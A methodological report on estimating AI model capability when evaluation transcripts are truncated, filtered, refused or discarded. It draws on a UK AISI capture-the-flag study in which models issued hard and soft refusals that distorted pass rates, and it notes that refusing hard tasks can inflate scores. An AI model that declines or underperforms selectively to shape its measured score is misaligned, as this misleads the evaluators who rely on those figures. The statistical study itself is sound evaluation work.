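# Inferring model capabilities from filtered or truncated evaluation transcripts

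## What do evaluators see of a model's ability, and what is missing from the record?

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. Evaluators give the model a set of tasks, let it make one or more attempts at each, grade the attempts and publish a pass rate, the share of attempts that solved the task. Pass rates inform decisions about release and deployment, so it matters whether a score of 60% means that the model failed at the task in the other 40% of attempts. Quite often, some of those attempts counted as failures because they reached a length limit, a safety filter stopped the answer, a reviewer threw the attempt out for cheating, or the grading program misread it.

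Inferring a model's ability from an incomplete record is mostly a statistical problem, and an old one. Survey researchers have long dealt with people who don't answer, and doctors with tests that miss cases. A run is one attempt by one model at one task. A transcript is the stored record of a run: the task instruction, the model's messages, its calls to tools such as a web browser, what the tools returned, and sometimes the model's reasoning. A run has a missing outcome if nobody knows its true result because it was cut short, blocked, discarded or never graded.

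### From task to published score

In a capture-the-flag task, a standard exercise in computer security, evaluators hide a string of characters (the flag) in a deliberately vulnerable system, and an agent (a language model that works in a loop with tools) has to find it. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides such a run into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are the instructions, tools and settings. During execution, the model writes text, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats until it submits an answer or hits a step limit, a timeout or a cost cap. A grader then marks the run as a pass or a fail by comparing the submission with the right answer, running tests on it or asking another language model to judge it. The published score is the average of these results.

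Information can be lost at several points on this path. A run that hits a limit usually has no submission, or only a partial one, and the grader marks it as a failure. This is common when limits are tight. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) reports that fixed text budgets cut short 65% of responses on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and 57% on MedQA, a medical one. A judge model then scored the fragments, typically giving a 0 or a 1 where a correct answer earns a 2. Whether the limit makes the score wrong depends on what the benchmark is supposed to measure. Kirgis and colleagues argue that if it is supposed to measure a general capacity for cyberattacks, a budget that stops the agent early undermines the measurement. If it explicitly measures this model with this budget, the score is valid but may not carry over to anyone with a bigger budget.

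Filtering and a model's own refusals also hide what it can do, because both look the same as incompetence in a table of passes and fails. Developers often place filters around commercial models to screen requests and answers, and an outside tester may not see them working.

People also remove data when they clean it, sometimes rightly. Kirgis and colleagues found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks in τ-Bench Airline, a simulated customer-service test: nine contradicted the airline's own policy, eight had ambiguous instructions and eight had database or grading faults. Removing those tasks raised the average score of 13 agents, measured as the share of tasks an agent solves five times out of five, from 20.8% to 40.0%. The researchers had built their criteria from tasks that almost every agent failed. Those tasks are a sensible place to look for errors, but removing them also raises scores, so much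 depends on the manual check of each one. Discarding single runs because the model cheated is a harder case, since which runs are removed then depends on what the model did.

Stored logs may also omit whole runs or parts of them. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers from several testing bodies, treats removing incomplete runs and sensitive information as ordinary preparation, and its worked example keeps only transcripts marked "complete". This filtering does little harm to a study of how models phrase refusals, but it does a lot of harm to a pass rate later calculated from the cleaned database.

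Finally, a detector may mislabel a transcript. A detector is any person, program or model that labels transcripts, for example as solved, refused or cheated. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug in HCAST, a suite of software tasks, that led to a 16% underestimate for the model Sonnet 4.5. Dubois and colleagues searched transcripts for refusals using the keywords "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search caught a few refusals but missed others, because models phrase refusals in many ways.

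### Can do, did, and tends to do

The pass rate measures performance in the recorded runs. Capability is what the model can do when it tries, under stated conditions. "Tries" is an awkward word to use about software, but the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) give a careful account of it in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*. On their account, a model is able to do X if, under some set of background conditions (such as a particular prompt and sampling method), it reliably succeeds at X whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output was directed at doing X.

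They offer a behavioural test for "directed at". If a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, but stay the same when the question is reworded as "the sum of 23 and 34". A model told to output 57 whatever the question gets the original sum right but fails the test. A model that apologises and declines also fails, because its apology is the same whichever numbers it is given.

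Evaluators should therefore collect many outputs under several sets of conditions, discard those that were not attempts, and judge the model on the rest. Harding and Sharadin warn that the evidence weakens as more outputs are discarded, and that evaluators should be wary when a model tries only on a narrow range of questions. This warning probably deserves more prominence, because if a model declines the hard tasks and attempts the easy ones, a thousand remaining attempts will overstate its ability on the whole set as badly as fifty would.

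Their account also helps with filters. If a perfect filter stops every harmful output, the model and filter together lack the harmful ability, but the model alone still has it; the filter "masks" it. An evaluator therefore has to say whether the test was of the model alone or of the model with its filter. They concede that a harder case is a model trained to be so harmless that no prompt gets it to try. Most people would say that the ability has gone, yet "it would succeed if it tried" might still be true. They mention a possible fix from the literature on human abilities but don't commit to it. In practice nobody has tried every prompt, so an evaluator who sees only refusals cannot tell this model from one that needs a better prompt.

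Propensity is what the model tends to do. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) point out that more capability never hurts on a task, whereas a tendency can be too strong or too weak. One of their test questions offers $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, or a 1% chance of $500, with expected values of $10, $15 and $5. A reckless model takes the $500 gamble and a timid one takes the $10, so both get it wrong even though their arithmetic is sound.

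The tendency that matters most for incomplete transcripts is the tendency to try at all, which Harding and Sharadin suggest reporting separately. If a model never succeeds without trying, then

pass rate = (share of runs in which it tries) × (success rate when it tries).

A model that tries in 70% of runs and succeeds in 80% of those has a pass rate of 56%, the same as a model that always tries and succeeds 56% of the time. The difference matters to anyone worried about misuse, because a clever prompt could quickly raise the first model's pass rate by getting it to try more often.

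### What 6,390 transcripts contained

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, checked how far this had affected its own results. It gave nine models from two developers, anonymised as A and B, ten attempts each at 71 capture-the-flag tasks, ranging from novice to expert level, for a total of 6,390 runs. The agent had five tools: Python, a command line, two programs for taking software apart, and a "submit" tool for entering the flag. A run ended when the agent submitted the correct flag, exceeded the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) or used 2.5 million tokens (words or pieces of words). There was no penalty for wrong guesses. If the model wrote a message without using a tool, it was automatically prompted to continue.

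Before the researchers read the transcripts, the results looked straightforward. The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, two to four times as many as models from early 2024.

About 30% of the transcripts of a model called B4 ran to some 800 messages, and 95% of the model's messages in those transcripts were variants of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 mostly sent these refusals through the submit tool, which it called about 85 times per attempt (60,000 calls in 710 attempts). The software treated each refusal as a wrong flag and prompted B4 for another. A text search found a stock refusal in 10% of the transcripts of B5, the developer's newest model, and a warning about the developer's usage policy in 31% of them.

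Other models, A1, B2 and B3, would start a task, then say it was impossible, ask the user for help or summarise their progress, and stop using tools. AISI calls these soft refusals. Models B1, B2 and B3 used a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages, where full compliance with the set-up would give nearly 100%. Soft refusals are hard to interpret, because a model that has really run out of ideas will also write that it can't solve the task. Hard refusals are easier to interpret. AISI concluded that it could not comment on whether B4 could solve tasks it had never attempted.

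The effect of a 30% refusal rate on a model's score depends on how the refusals are distributed across tasks. AISI counted a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. If the model refuses a random 30% of attempts, the chance that it refuses all ten attempts at a given task is 0.3 to the tenth power, about six in a million, so the score barely changes. If it refuses every attempt at 30% of the tasks, the overall refusal rate is the same, but the test no longer measures its ability on those tasks.

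The study has gaps, most of which UK AISI lists. The model that scanned for soft refusals read one message at a time, without reasoning or tool calls, and covered only a small subset of tasks. The researchers spot-checked its labels but did not measure its error rate. They also did not repair the refusals and run B4 again, so the study shows that B4's score was unreliable but not how far off it was.

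### One hundred runs

From here on, this report uses an invented example in which a model makes 100 runs, of which 60 pass, 25 fail and 15 have missing outcomes. The model's pass rate depends on how the evaluator treats the missing outcomes.

| Treatment of the 15 missing outcomes | Calculation | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 60 / 100 | 60% |
| Drop them | 60 / 85 | 70.6% |
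| Count them as successes | 75 / 100 | 75% |

The outer two figures are the worst-case bounds, the lowest and highest pass rates compatible with the data. The middle figure assumes that the missing runs would have passed at the same rate as the others, or between 10 and 11 of the 15.

With 10,000 runs in the same proportions, the standard error from sampling would fall from about 5 percentage points to about half a point, but the range would still be 60% to 75%. Statisticians call a quantity identified if unlimited data of the kind collected, together with the stated assumptions, would determine its value. The pass rate among runs with a known outcome is identified, but the pass rate over all runs is not identified without an assumption about the missing outcomes.

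There are three usual assumptions about why outcomes are missing. Outcomes are *missing completely at random* if the loss has nothing to do with the task, the model or the result. For example, a server crash might wipe a random batch of runs, and dropping those runs only reduces the sample size. Outcomes are *missing at random* if, among runs with the same recorded features, whether an outcome is missing does not depend on what it was. Suppose a filter reads only the task instruction, and blocks 40% of runs on exploit-writing tasks and 2% of the rest. Exploit-writing tasks are overrepresented among the blocked runs, but within each kind of task the blocked runs would have gone about as well as the ones that got through. Outcomes are *missing not at random* if the loss depends on the unseen result even among runs with the same recorded features. If a filter reads the answer and blocks only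 the exploits that work, the record will contain the model's failed exploits but not its successful ones.

Missing data is easy to misclassify. Data lost to safety refusals, for example, is probably not missing completely at random, since refusals depend on what the task asks for. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) nevertheless lists refusals with slow connections and exceeded rate limits as sources of data missing completely at random.

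Evaluators can sometimes narrow down why answers are missing. *AMEL* (2026), a study of whether earlier messages sway a model that acts as a judge, could not extract a yes or no from 5,965 of 84,088 responses. The failure rate was 9.71% in the baseline condition and 6.29% when the preceding messages leaned towards "no", a difference far too large to be due to chance. The answers were therefore not missing completely at random, but telling whether they were missing at random or missing not at random would require the missing answers themselves.

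A detector's sensitivity is the share of true cases it flags, and its specificity is the share of non-cases it leaves alone. If 20 of 100 transcripts contain a refusal, a scanner that flags 15 of them has a sensitivity of 75%. If it also flags 4 of the other 80, its specificity is 95%. Its total of 19 refusals is close to the true count, even though it has mislabelled nine transcripts. Language models used as checkers tend to do better on one of these measures than the other. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested 14 of them on sorting valid labels from invalid ones, and all 14 missed the same 26% of the invalid labels, so none can have had a sensitivity to invalid labels above 74%.

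The word "truncated" causes confusion because AI practitioners and statisticians use it differently. In AI practice, it describes a text that stopped early. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026), for instance, defines a truncation rate as the share of trials that end at the length cap. Statisticians would call such a run censored, because they know that it took place and that it had not finished when observation stopped. They call data truncated when some cases never enter it, so the analyst may not know those cases existed. An evaluator who deletes unfinished runs before sharing the file turns censoring into truncation, which is the worse problem. Anyone who receives the remaining 85 runs of the example will calculate 70.6% and cannot find out that the answer could have been 60% or 75%.

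## What can be concluded about runs whose outcome is missing?

In the 100-run example, the pass rate could be anywhere from 60% to 75% because 15 outcomes are missing. To narrow that range, an evaluator has to make assumptions about the missing runs, and some assumptions are much easier to defend than others.

### Bounds without any assumption

The overall pass rate is an average of two rates, each weighted by its share of the runs:

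pass rate = (observed share × pass rate of observed runs) + (missing share × pass rate of missing runs).

The record contains every number here except the pass rate of the missing runs, which must be between 0 and 1. Setting it to 0 gives the lower bound, 0.85 × 60/85 = 60%. Setting it to 1 adds the missing share, 15%, and gives the upper bound, 75%. The bounds therefore differ by the missing share, regardless of the number of runs.

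Papers on these worst-case bounds usually cite the economist Charles Manski. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, derive them again for ratings on a scale from 1 to M, where the distance between the lower and upper bounds is (M − 1) times the missing share. On a five-point scale with 15% of ratings missing, the bounds on the average are 0.6 points apart. The bounds are sharp, which means that no method can narrow them without further information. They don't include sampling error, which adds to the uncertainty.

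*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin et al., 2026) gives an example of the bounds. It tests whether models know when to act on a request, when to ask a question first, and when to propose relaxing an impossible constraint. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, completed 8,455 of 8,640 tasks and hit a token limit on the other 185. It made the right decision on 7,211 tasks. The tasks come in matched pairs, with three pairs to a group, and the benchmark also counts how often the model got a whole pair or a whole group right.

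| Measure | Unfinished answers count as wrong | Units with unfinished answers dropped | Unfinished answers count as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single decisions (8,640 tasks) | 83.46% | 85.29% | 85.60% |
| Both decisions in a pair (4,320 pairs) | 70.12% | 72.95% | 73.45% |
| All six in a group (1,440 groups) | 34.86% | 38.73% | 36.53% |

For single decisions, the bounds are only 2.14 points apart, so the choice of treatment hardly matters. In the last row, dropping the incomplete groups gives a higher score than counting every unfinished answer as right, which is the most the model could have achieved. This happens because 120 of the 144 groups with an unfinished answer already contained a wrong answer, so they had failed whatever the missing answer was. Dropping the incomplete groups excludes these known failures from the score.

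When a task is scored over several attempts, its result can be known even if some attempts are missing. One observed failure means the task is unsolved if all five attempts must succeed, while one observed success means it is solved if only one of ten must succeed, as in UK AISI's capture-the-flag study. The bounds therefore have to be calculated over tasks rather than attempts, counting as missing only the tasks whose result is still undecided.

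Bounds this narrow can support conclusions. On the 4,320 tasks that all the main models answered, GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy would be at most 85.67%, even if every unfinished answer would have been right. Anthropic's Claude-5-Sonnet finished every answer and scored higher, at 87.25%. The two models ran under different settings, so this is a ranking of two set-ups. Li and colleagues also checked whether each answer contained a valid action, question or repair. GPT-OSS-120B passed this stricter check on 32.57% of all tasks, and would have passed on only 34.71% if every unfinished answer had been valid. Unfinished answers therefore cannot explain why it so often chose the right response and then failed to carry it out.

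Without making an assumption, evaluators can narrow the bounds only by losing fewer outcomes. In their final round of recovery, Li and colleagues made 577 further attempts at unfinished tasks and got 515 complete answers, which cut the missing share from about 8.1% to 2.1%. But the resulting answers had different token limits, from 2,048 to 6,144, so the score no longer describes the model under one fixed token limit.

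### Assuming only a direction

An evaluator who knows why runs are missing can sometimes narrow the range of possible pass rates. If runs go missing because they are long, and long runs tend to be hard, the missing runs probably pass no more often than the observed ones. Under that assumption, the upper bound falls from 75% to the observed pass rate of 70.6%, while the lower bound stays at 60%. For GPT-OSS-120B, the same assumption gives a range of 83.46–85.29%.

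If a filter blocks working exploits, we should instead assume that the missing runs pass at least as often as the observed ones, and the range becomes 70.6–75%. The record is identical in both cases and the two ranges overlap only at 70.6%, so all the extra information comes from knowing why the runs went missing.

The direction isn't always obvious. An agent might give up quickly on hopeless tasks and use up its budget on those it is close to solving, so the capped runs could be better than average. Still, assuming a direction is a modest assumption, and people can debate it in plain language, unlike most of the alternatives.

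### Reweighting the runs that remain

To get a single number, an evaluator has to assume more. The usual choice is that outcomes are missing at random given some recorded feature, such as the difficulty of the task. Suppose the 100 runs divide like this:

| Difficulty | Runs | Outcome known | Passed | Pass rate when known | Weight per known run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | 45 | 40 | 88.9% | 50/45 = 1.11 |
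| Hard | 50 | 40 | 20 | 50.0% | 50/40 = 1.25 |

Hard runs make up half of the total but only 40 of the 85 known outcomes, so the plain average of 70.6% gives easy runs too much weight. Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by using the known runs of each difficulty to represent the missing ones. The evaluator divides each known pass by the chance that a run of that difficulty kept its outcome, which is 45/50 for easy runs and 40/50 for hard ones. The 40 easy passes become 44.4 and the 20 hard passes become 25, for an estimated pass rate of 69.4% across all 100 runs.

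If n runs of the same difficulty have a true pass rate p, about n × p of them pass. If the loss of outcomes does not depend on the result, about n × p × e of those passes stay on record, where e is the chance that a run of that difficulty keeps its outcome. Dividing by e then recovers n × p. If passing runs are more likely to lose their outcomes than failing runs of the same difficulty, fewer than n × p × e passes stay on record, and dividing by e gives too low a number.

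Here the correction changes the estimate by only about one point, because the losses are mild. Suppose instead that we have outcomes for all 50 easy runs, with 45 passes, but for only 10 of the 50 hard runs, with 5 passes. Dropping the missing runs gives a pass rate of 50/60, or 83.3%, while weighting gives 70%.

Reweighting also makes almost no difference if the feature has little to do with success. In Li and colleagues' data, 0.03% of answers to the smallest problems were unfinished, compared with 5.17% for the largest. But on the 4,320-task subset, GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on completed answers was 84.3%, 86.4% and 85.4% for the three sizes, so weighting by size leaves the total at 85.4%, the same as dropping the unfinished answers. The kind of problem also matters, since 115 of the 185 unfinished answers came from problems about allocating objects to people. And within the largest size,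 the unfinished problems may be the hardest ones, which weighting by size cannot correct.

Weighting works only if every kind of task keeps some usable runs, a condition called positivity. If none of the 50 hard runs has a known outcome, their weight would be 50/0, which is undefined, because there are no observed hard runs to represent the missing ones. With 45 passes among 50 easy runs, the worst-case bounds on the overall pass rate are 45% and 95%. The evaluator can report those bounds, restrict the claim to easy tasks, or use a statistical model to extrapolate from easy tasks to hard ones. The same problem arises with UK AISI's model B4 if it refused every attempt at certain tasks.

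Estimates become imprecise well before the number of runs with known outcomes reaches zero. With 10 known hard runs instead of 40, each stands for five hard runs, and the standard error of the hard pass rate doubles from about 8 percentage points to 16. Sorting runs by more features makes it more believable that the missing and observed runs in each cell are alike, but it also leaves more cells with few or no usable runs.

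### Why the record cannot settle the matter

Of the 50 hard runs in the table, 20 passed, 20 failed and 10 are missing. The record would look the same whether all, none or half of the missing runs had passed. Only the last case fits the assumption that hard runs are missing at random, and no statistical test on the 40 known outcomes can distinguish it from the other two.

Even when outcomes are missing, the record can show whether the loss depends on recorded features, such as which model gave the answer. In *AMEL*, a study of models as judges, the software could not extract a yes or no from 28.4% of Qwen3 30B's answers and 22.3% of Claude Opus 4.6's, against 0.05% of DeepSeek V4 Flash's. Qwen and Claude often wrote conditional answers, beginning with phrases such as "This depends on". An analysis that pools the judges should therefore account for which model gave each answer. Close calls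 probably lead to more conditional answers, but checking that requires reading them.

A random sample of the missing runs is enough for such a check. Suppose an evaluator has 10,000 runs, 1,500 of them with missing outcomes, and recovers the outcomes of 100 of the missing runs, chosen at random. The estimated pass rate among the missing runs then has a standard error of at most 5 percentage points. Since the missing runs are only 15% of the total, this adds less than one point to the standard error of the overall rate. The sample has to be random because the runs that are easiest to recover may have a different pass rate from the other missing runs.

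### Modelling the loss

If nobody can recover the missing outcomes, another option is to model the loss itself. The best-known selection model comes from the economist James Heckman, who published it in 1979. Economists see wages only for people who have jobs, and people who would earn little may be less likely to take one. Heckman's model has one equation for the outcome and another for whether anyone observes it. For test runs they might be:

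score = a + b × difficulty + u

outcome known if c + d × difficulty + g × Z + v > 0

The model assumes that u and v, the unexplained parts, follow a joint normal distribution. Z affects whether the outcome survives but not the score. If u and v are uncorrelated, the outcomes are missing at random given difficulty and Z. If the correlation is positive, runs that go unexpectedly well are also more likely to stay on the record, so the observed scores are too high. The second equation predicts the chance that each run's outcome survives. Under the normality assumption, this chance determines the expected size of the bias, which the first equation includes as an extra variable. A variant of the model handles pass/fail outcomes.

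The correction relies heavily on the assumption of a normal distribution. Without a good Z, the correction depends on difficulty alone, and the data are barely enough to separate the effect of selection from that of difficulty. Chen and colleagues warn that such assumptions are hard to check and that a wrong one can give a misleading estimate.

Evaluators have an advantage over economists because they can often create Z by randomising. Suppose they randomly assign half of 100 runs to a strict setting that loses many outcomes and half to a lenient one. The strict half has 26 passes, 11 failures and 13 missing outcomes, so its pass rate is between 52% and 78%. The lenient half has 34 passes, 14 failures and 2 missing outcomes, so its pass rate is between 68% and 72%. Randomisation makes the underlying pass rate the same in both halves, apart from chance, so it must lie in both ranges, which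 means between 68% and 72%. This method doesn't require assuming a normal distribution.

With only 50 runs in each half, sampling error of six or seven points would obscure this gain, though with thousands it would not. The gain also comes entirely from the lenient half, which suggests that a small set of well-recorded runs may be more informative than a large set with many missing outcomes. The setting must also change only what gets recorded, a condition that fails if an agent is blocked and then tries another approach.

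### Using the transcript as a clue

A run with a missing outcome often leaves a lot of text behind. If a language model predicts from that text whether the run would have succeeded, and its answer is filled in as the outcome, its mistakes go straight into the pass rate. A more careful way to use the same evidence is through a shadow variable, a measurement that exists for every run, is related to the outcome and, once the true outcome and the recorded features are fixed, is unrelated to whether the outcome is missing.

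Suppose a language model reads the first 50 messages of each of the 100 runs and rates the agent's progress as high or low. Among the 60 known passes, it gives a high rating to 48, or 80%. Among the 25 known failures it does so for 5, or 20%. It also gives a high rating to 6 of the 15 missing runs. If m of the missing runs would have passed, and the ratings behave in the same way for missing runs as for known ones, then

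0.8 × m + 0.2 × (15 − m) = 6.

So m is 5, and the overall pass rate is 65%. The rater is wrong in a fifth of the known cases, but the equation allows for its errors.

The measurement gives a single answer only if it can distinguish between all the possible outcomes, a condition called completeness. If the rater gave high marks to half of the passes and half of the failures, m would drop out of the equation. A high/low rating can separate pass from fail, but it generally can't separate five levels of customer satisfaction. Chen and colleagues therefore drop the completeness condition and compute bounds instead. In partly simulated experiments with real customer-service dialogues, their bounds were about 89% narrower than the worst-case bounds, and the midpoints had around 41% less error than established methods for outcomes missing not at random.

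It's not clear that this would carry over to agent transcripts, because a run that stops early lacks its ending, whereas a customer who leaves no rating still leaves a complete conversation. The rater in the example therefore reads only the first 50 messages and discards later evidence. The problem is worse for blocked runs. If a filter looks for exploit code and the rater also treats exploit code as a sign of progress, highly rated runs will be blocked more often, even among runs with the same true outcome. Chen and colleagues advise measuring things related to the outcome and avoiding things related to whether it is missing, but they accept that these aims can conflict.

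They acknowledge that the central assumption can't be tested, and they offer a way to relax it. In the example, there are 5 missing passes and 60 known ones, so the odds that a passing run is missing are 1 to 12. The strict assumption makes these odds the same for high-rated and low-rated passes. If the odds can differ from the average by a factor of up to 1.5, for both passes and failures, the estimated pass rate widens from exactly 65% to between 62.6% and 67.1%, which is still much narrower than 60–75%.

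### Incomplete tables of models and questions

Comparisons between many models often start from a table with a row for each model, a column for each question, and some empty cells. Item response models, which come from educational testing, fill the empty cells indirectly by estimating an ability for each model, and an easiness and a discrimination for each question. Discrimination is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The chance of a right answer rises along an S-shaped curve as discrimination × ability + easiness increases. A model's estimated ability therefore takes into account how hard its questions were. Standard fitting uses only the filled cells, so it relies on the empty ones being missing at random.

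*An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* tests this on simulated tables, by default 1,000 models by 1,000 questions. When cells were deleted completely at random, at rates up to 80%, the paper's new fitting method was about as accurate as most of the alternatives, and accuracy declined as more cells went missing. The results were similar when the chance of deletion rose with a cell's row and column number, which the paper uses to represent data missing at random. This second test is easier than that label suggests, because the simulation draws abilities and difficulties without regard to position in the table, so the deletions are unrelated to a model's ability or a question's difficulty.

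To represent data missing not at random, the simulation deletes every wrong answer to selected questions. The established program mirt never converged in these tests, while the new method still recovered the rankings well. But the deletions affect the same questions for every model, and the other questions stay complete, which leaves plenty of data for ranking the models. Real refusals differ between models, and a model that declines questions it would get wrong gains an advantage over one that attempts them. The simulation doesn't cover that case.

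The paper is also inconsistent about safety refusals. It classifies them as missing completely at random, but uses questions that trigger safety mechanisms to motivate its simulation of data missing not at random.

The research organisation Epoch AI maintains a capabilities index of 264 models and 59 benchmarks, in which some models lack scores on some benchmarks. It excludes models with fewer than four benchmark scores to avoid very uncertain estimates, a rough counterpart to positivity. If a model has several scores on one benchmark under different settings, Epoch AI keeps the highest to capture the upper end of the model's ability. Fourteen of the benchmarks rely on developer-reported scores. If developers are more likely to publish good results than bad ones, the gaps in those scores are not random, and requiring at least four scores per model does not correct for this.

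### When the judge declines

An outcome can also be missing because the judge model refused to grade the run. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested whether 25 judge models gave the same verdict on two wordings of each request, using 880 items. On one task, the judge had to pick the more relevant of two passages from a medical collection about COVID-19. A Claude Sonnet model refused 24.7% of these calls and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 5.1%, while the other judges refused essentially none.

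The researchers separate refusals from malformed answers. If the provider marks a call as declined, they remove that pair of wordings from the score, because the judge gave no verdict. If the judge finishes an answer that the software can't read, they keep the pair and count it as a disagreement. These different treatments of missing data are both defensible, and they matter a lot for the Sonnet model, which also gave malformed answers to 22.4% of the relevance calls. Providers use different codes for a refusal, so software that recognises only one company's code would report a refusal rate of zero for all the others and count their refusals as inconsistency in the judges.

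Bellibatlu and colleagues describe the refused verdicts as not missing at random. They add that a change of wording can itself cause a refusal, so the experiment partly determines which pairs have both verdicts. They therefore also compare judges on the items that all of them answered, give a version of the score that counts every refusal as a disagreement, and report worst-case bounds, which they say are wide when refusals are common. As a rough illustration, if a judge refuses a quarter of calls under each wording, between a quarter and a half of the pairs lack at least one verdict, depending on how often the two refusals coincide. The bounds on its consistency are then 25 to 50 percentage points apart.

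### How wrong would the assumption have to be?

Bounds that wide will rarely decide anything, and an estimate that rests on an untestable assumption is also unsatisfying. A sensitivity analysis calculates how different the missing runs would have to be from the observed ones to overturn a conclusion. If 60 of 100 runs are known passes and 15 are missing, the claim that the model passes at least 65% of runs requires 5 of the missing runs to pass, a rate of 33%. That claim holds unless the missing runs passed at less than about half the observed rate of 70.6%. A claim of at least 70% requires 10 of the 15 to pass, so it fails if the missing runs did slightly worse than the observed ones.

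The calculation can also keep the easy and hard runs separate. In the table below, the missing runs have lower odds of passing than known runs of the same difficulty, by a factor k. (A pass rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1.)

| k | Missing easy runs that pass (of 5) | Missing hard runs that pass (of 10) | Overall pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (missing at random) | 4.4 | 5.0 | 69.4% |
| 2 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 67.3% |
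| 4 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 65.3% |
| 10 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 63.1% |

The 65% claim fails once k exceeds about 4.5. The known runs offer a rough guide to how large k could plausibly be. Easy runs have odds of 8 to 1 and hard runs have even odds, so difficulty alone changes the odds by a factor of 8. An unrecorded feature with as large an effect could overturn the claim, but only if the missing runs differed sharply from the known ones on that feature.

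Missing outcomes create more uncertainty in a comparison between two models than in a single model's score. If each model has 15% of its outcomes missing, the worst-case range for the difference between them is 30 points wide, because the missing runs could all be successes for one model and failures for the other. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026), a survey of benchmark design, applies the same logic to labelling errors in a comparison of 2024 with the first eight months of 2026. The four larger increases would still be increases if 5% of the labels in each period were wrong in the least favourable way, but several smaller changes could be increases or decreases. This doesn't show that the actual error rate is below 5%.

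A common shortcut is to repeat the analysis without the most troublesome source of missing data. *AMEL* does this by leaving out Claude Opus 4.6, and the size of its main effect stays the same to two decimal places, so the result doesn't depend on that model. But the repeated analysis still includes Qwen3 30B, which had even more unreadable answers, and it can't show what any of the unreadable answers would have been.

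## What does a run stopped by a token limit reveal?

An agent that reaches its token limit without an answer has failed to solve the task within that limit, and the record is complete for that question. If evaluators want to know whether the agent would have solved the task with more tokens, the outcome is censored, because the limit stopped the run before the agent finished.

A company that pays for 4,000 tokens per request cares whether the model succeeds within that limit. Someone worried about misuse should care more about whether it succeeds with a higher limit, since an attacker can buy more tokens.

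### The same runs at two limits

If an evaluator collects a new set of 100 runs, each with a limit of 4,000 tokens, the transcripts show when each run finished. The evaluator can therefore also work out which runs had finished by 1,000 tokens.

| | At 1,000 tokens | At 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40 | 65 |
| Wrong | 5 | 20 |
| Unfinished | 55 | 15 |
| Success within the budget | 40% | 65% |
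| Accuracy among finished runs | 89% | 76% |

With the higher limit, success within the budget rises from 40% to 65%, while accuracy among finished runs falls from 89% to 76%. The model is the same at both limits, but the higher one adds 40 runs that finish between 1,000 and 4,000 tokens, and only 25 of those are correct. Accuracy among finished runs therefore describes a different group of runs at each limit, and a developer who published only that figure could raise it by lowering the limit. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reports every accuracy next to the share of runs that gave an answer, so readers can see whether a higher accuracy comes with fewer answers.

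With unlimited tokens, the success rate would be between 65% and 80%, depending on how many of the 15 unfinished runs would have succeeded. Some capped runs would never finish, even with a higher limit. In *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, Qwen3-30B-A3B sometimes got stuck writing endless accent marks in response to adversarial prompts.

Evaluators can calculate results for a lower limit from existing runs, but not for a higher one. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) points out that even the lower-limit calculation assumes the limit doesn't affect what the model writes before reaching it. An agent that knows its remaining budget may hurry, so its first 1,000 tokens under a limit of 4,000 may differ from what it would write under a limit of 1,000.

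### Combining runs with different limits

If all runs have the same limit, the evaluator can count how many are unfinished at each point. This is harder when the limits differ. Suppose the evaluator also has 100 runs on the same tasks with a limit of 1,000 tokens, and 44 of them finished. The evaluator then has to estimate what share of all 200 runs would still be unfinished at 4,000 tokens, because the other 56 runs were stopped at 1,000.

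Counting the 56 as still unfinished gives 71 out of 200, or 35.5%. This is too high, because many of them would have finished by then. Dropping them gives 15 out of 144, or 10.4%, which is too low because it removes only slow runs.

Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published the standard solution in 1958. Their method divides the period into steps and, at each step, uses only the runs still under observation. At 1,000 tokens, 111 of the 200 runs (55.5%) are unfinished. The evaluator can follow 55 of these further, and 15 of them (27.3%) are still unfinished at 4,000 tokens. Multiplying the two shares gives an estimate of 15.1% for the share of all runs still unfinished at 4,000 tokens.

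The full method takes a step at every token count where a run finishes. If n runs are still going and under observation just before that point, and d of them finish there, the share still unfinished at token t is

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … ,

with one factor for each such point up to t. A capped run counts towards n until it reaches its limit and then drops out. Jiang and colleagues credit Chirag Nagpal with applying the method to the length of language-model outputs in 2025.

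### Right and wrong answers as rival events

The Kaplan–Meier method estimates when runs finish, but not whether they are correct. If an evaluator applies it to correct answers alone and treats wrong ones as censored, it overestimates success, because it assumes that a run that has already given a wrong answer could still give a right one. In the 100-run example, this would put success by 4,000 tokens at about 74% (if right and wrong answers are evenly mixed within each stretch of tokens), although the evaluator can count the correct answers directly and get 65%.

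Medical statisticians face the same problem when patients can die of several causes, and they use competing-risks models to deal with it. Here the competing events are finishing correctly and finishing wrongly. Each has a cause-specific hazard, the rate at which runs that are still unfinished end in that way. With only two steps, the hazards are simple proportions:

| Stretch of tokens | Unfinished at the start | Finish correctly | Finish wrongly |
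|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,000 | 100 | 40 (40%) | 5 (5%) |
| 1,000 to 4,000 | 55 | 25 (45%) | 15 (27%) |

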